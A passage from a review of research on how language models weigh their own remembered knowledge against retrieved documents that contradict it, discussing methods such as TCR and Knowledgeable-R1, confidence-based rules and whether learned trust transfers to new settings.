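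GPT-4o mini achieved a better balance with just a warning and no further training. Writing out a comparison of the two sources improved its results on wrong documents but worsened them on correct ones. A stronger model may already be able to judge when to reject a document but fail to do so under an ordinary prompt.

One question was where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years, and the document gave the city as Philadelphia. Before training, Llama recalled that he had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but still answered "Philadelphia" because the document was so detailed. After training, it answered "Chicago" and wrote that the document was an attempt to deceive. The answer was right, but the document's error was not evidence of deceit. Gemini 3 made a similar accusation when Karpathy showed it correct news articles. A model that learns to explain disagreement as deceit may also dismiss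 documents that correct an outdated belief.

Huang and colleagues also tried simple rules for choosing between GPT-4o's own answer and the document's. A rule based on the model's confidence in its own answer scored 74.3, averaged over right and wrong documents, while one based on its confidence in the document's answer scored 62.1. Models may therefore be better at estimating their confidence before reading, which is the first quantity in the log-odds sum, than the reliability of a document. But the model's confidence in the document's answer may also depend on how clearly the document states it, regardless of whether the source is right.

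### Giving the model a signal of conflict

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TCR that calculates three numbers before the model answers. The first measures whether the question and document are about the same thing, and the second measures whether they are factually consistent. The third estimates whether the model can answer without help. TCR converts these numbers into a form the model can use and adds them to the prompt with 20 trainable tokens, leaving the model itself unchanged.

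To train the first two measures, the researchers took facts from Wikidata and generated paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences. They trained the first measure to group contradictions with paraphrases, because they share a topic, and the second to separate them. TCR then applies the second measure to a question and a document. It is unclear what factual consistency means here, because "What is the capital of Poland?" makes no claim that a document could contradict.

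Models replaced their own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the third number was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. ClashEval showed a similar effect of confidence.

When the documents were correct, TCR raised the share of knowledge gaps that Llama 3 8B corrected from 42.4% to 69.2% on one set of questions. The results for incorrect documents contradict each other. According to the abstract, TCR reduced the rate at which misleading documents overrode correct answers by 29.3 percentage points. But in the detailed results, the rate with that label rises from 19.5% to 61.9%, although lower is supposed to be better. The label may be reversed, but we can't tell from these results whether TCR makes models more resistant to false documents.

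Pham and Tran tested TCR on Llama 3.1 8B alongside their own system and found that TCR did worse than an ordinary prompt. TCR scored 17.0 on GRACE and about −55 on ClashEval, while the ordinary prompt scored 27.5 and −40.2.

Knowledgeable-R1 (Lin et al., 2026) trains the balance between memory and context with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and the rewarded ones become more likely. Pham and Tran group it with TCR as a method that trains a preference between the two sources. Rewarding right answers doesn't avoid the problem with fixed preferences. If most training documents are right, following them will usually earn the reward, so the model may learn to follow documents even where most are wrong.

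### Does the learned trust transfer?

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues showed that brief training can shift whether a model favors its memory or the context. When a model trained on documents with 1% errors was then briefly trained on clean ones, its preference for memory declined. A model that began with clean documents became more willing to trust its memory after brief training on documents with errors, especially when it was confident. The second stage of training used only 1,000 people and 500 steps.

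The researchers suggest that developers could add errors when a model will search the open web, and remove them when it will use vetted legal or medical sources. This would build a context prior for one setting into the model. Adding errors could also make the model worse at using correct documents, since error rates above 1% did so in the earlier experiment.

A general estimate of source reliability would have to vary from one document to the next. In these experiments, every first paragraph had the same chance of an error and the text gave no clue to its reliability, so the model could not learn to tell good sources from bad. Researchers could test for this ability by putting a publisher's name on each document, giving one publisher many more errors than another, and then introducing new publishers along with their track records. A model that had only memorised which names to trust would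 fail. Some models might pass, since in the urn game they revised their estimates of a reporter's reliability once they saw which reports were true.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits of training carry over to new questions. Huang and colleagues report improvements on question sets they had not used in training. The trained Llama gained very little on ClashEval's wrong documents, but it knew few of those answers to begin with. Ye and colleagues tested TCR on biomedical and financial questions without further training. It scored 55.8 and 52.7, compared with 46.7 and 44.1 for an ordinary prompt. These scores combine results from all the documents, so TCR may have made the model better at finding information without making it better at judging whether it was true.

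Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably correct the balance either. Sun and colleagues had models write an explanation before choosing an answer, and plausible contradictions still misled the models. Written reasoning helped in the coin experiments, where the models could count the tosses, but a web page usually comes with no such record of its source's past accuracy.
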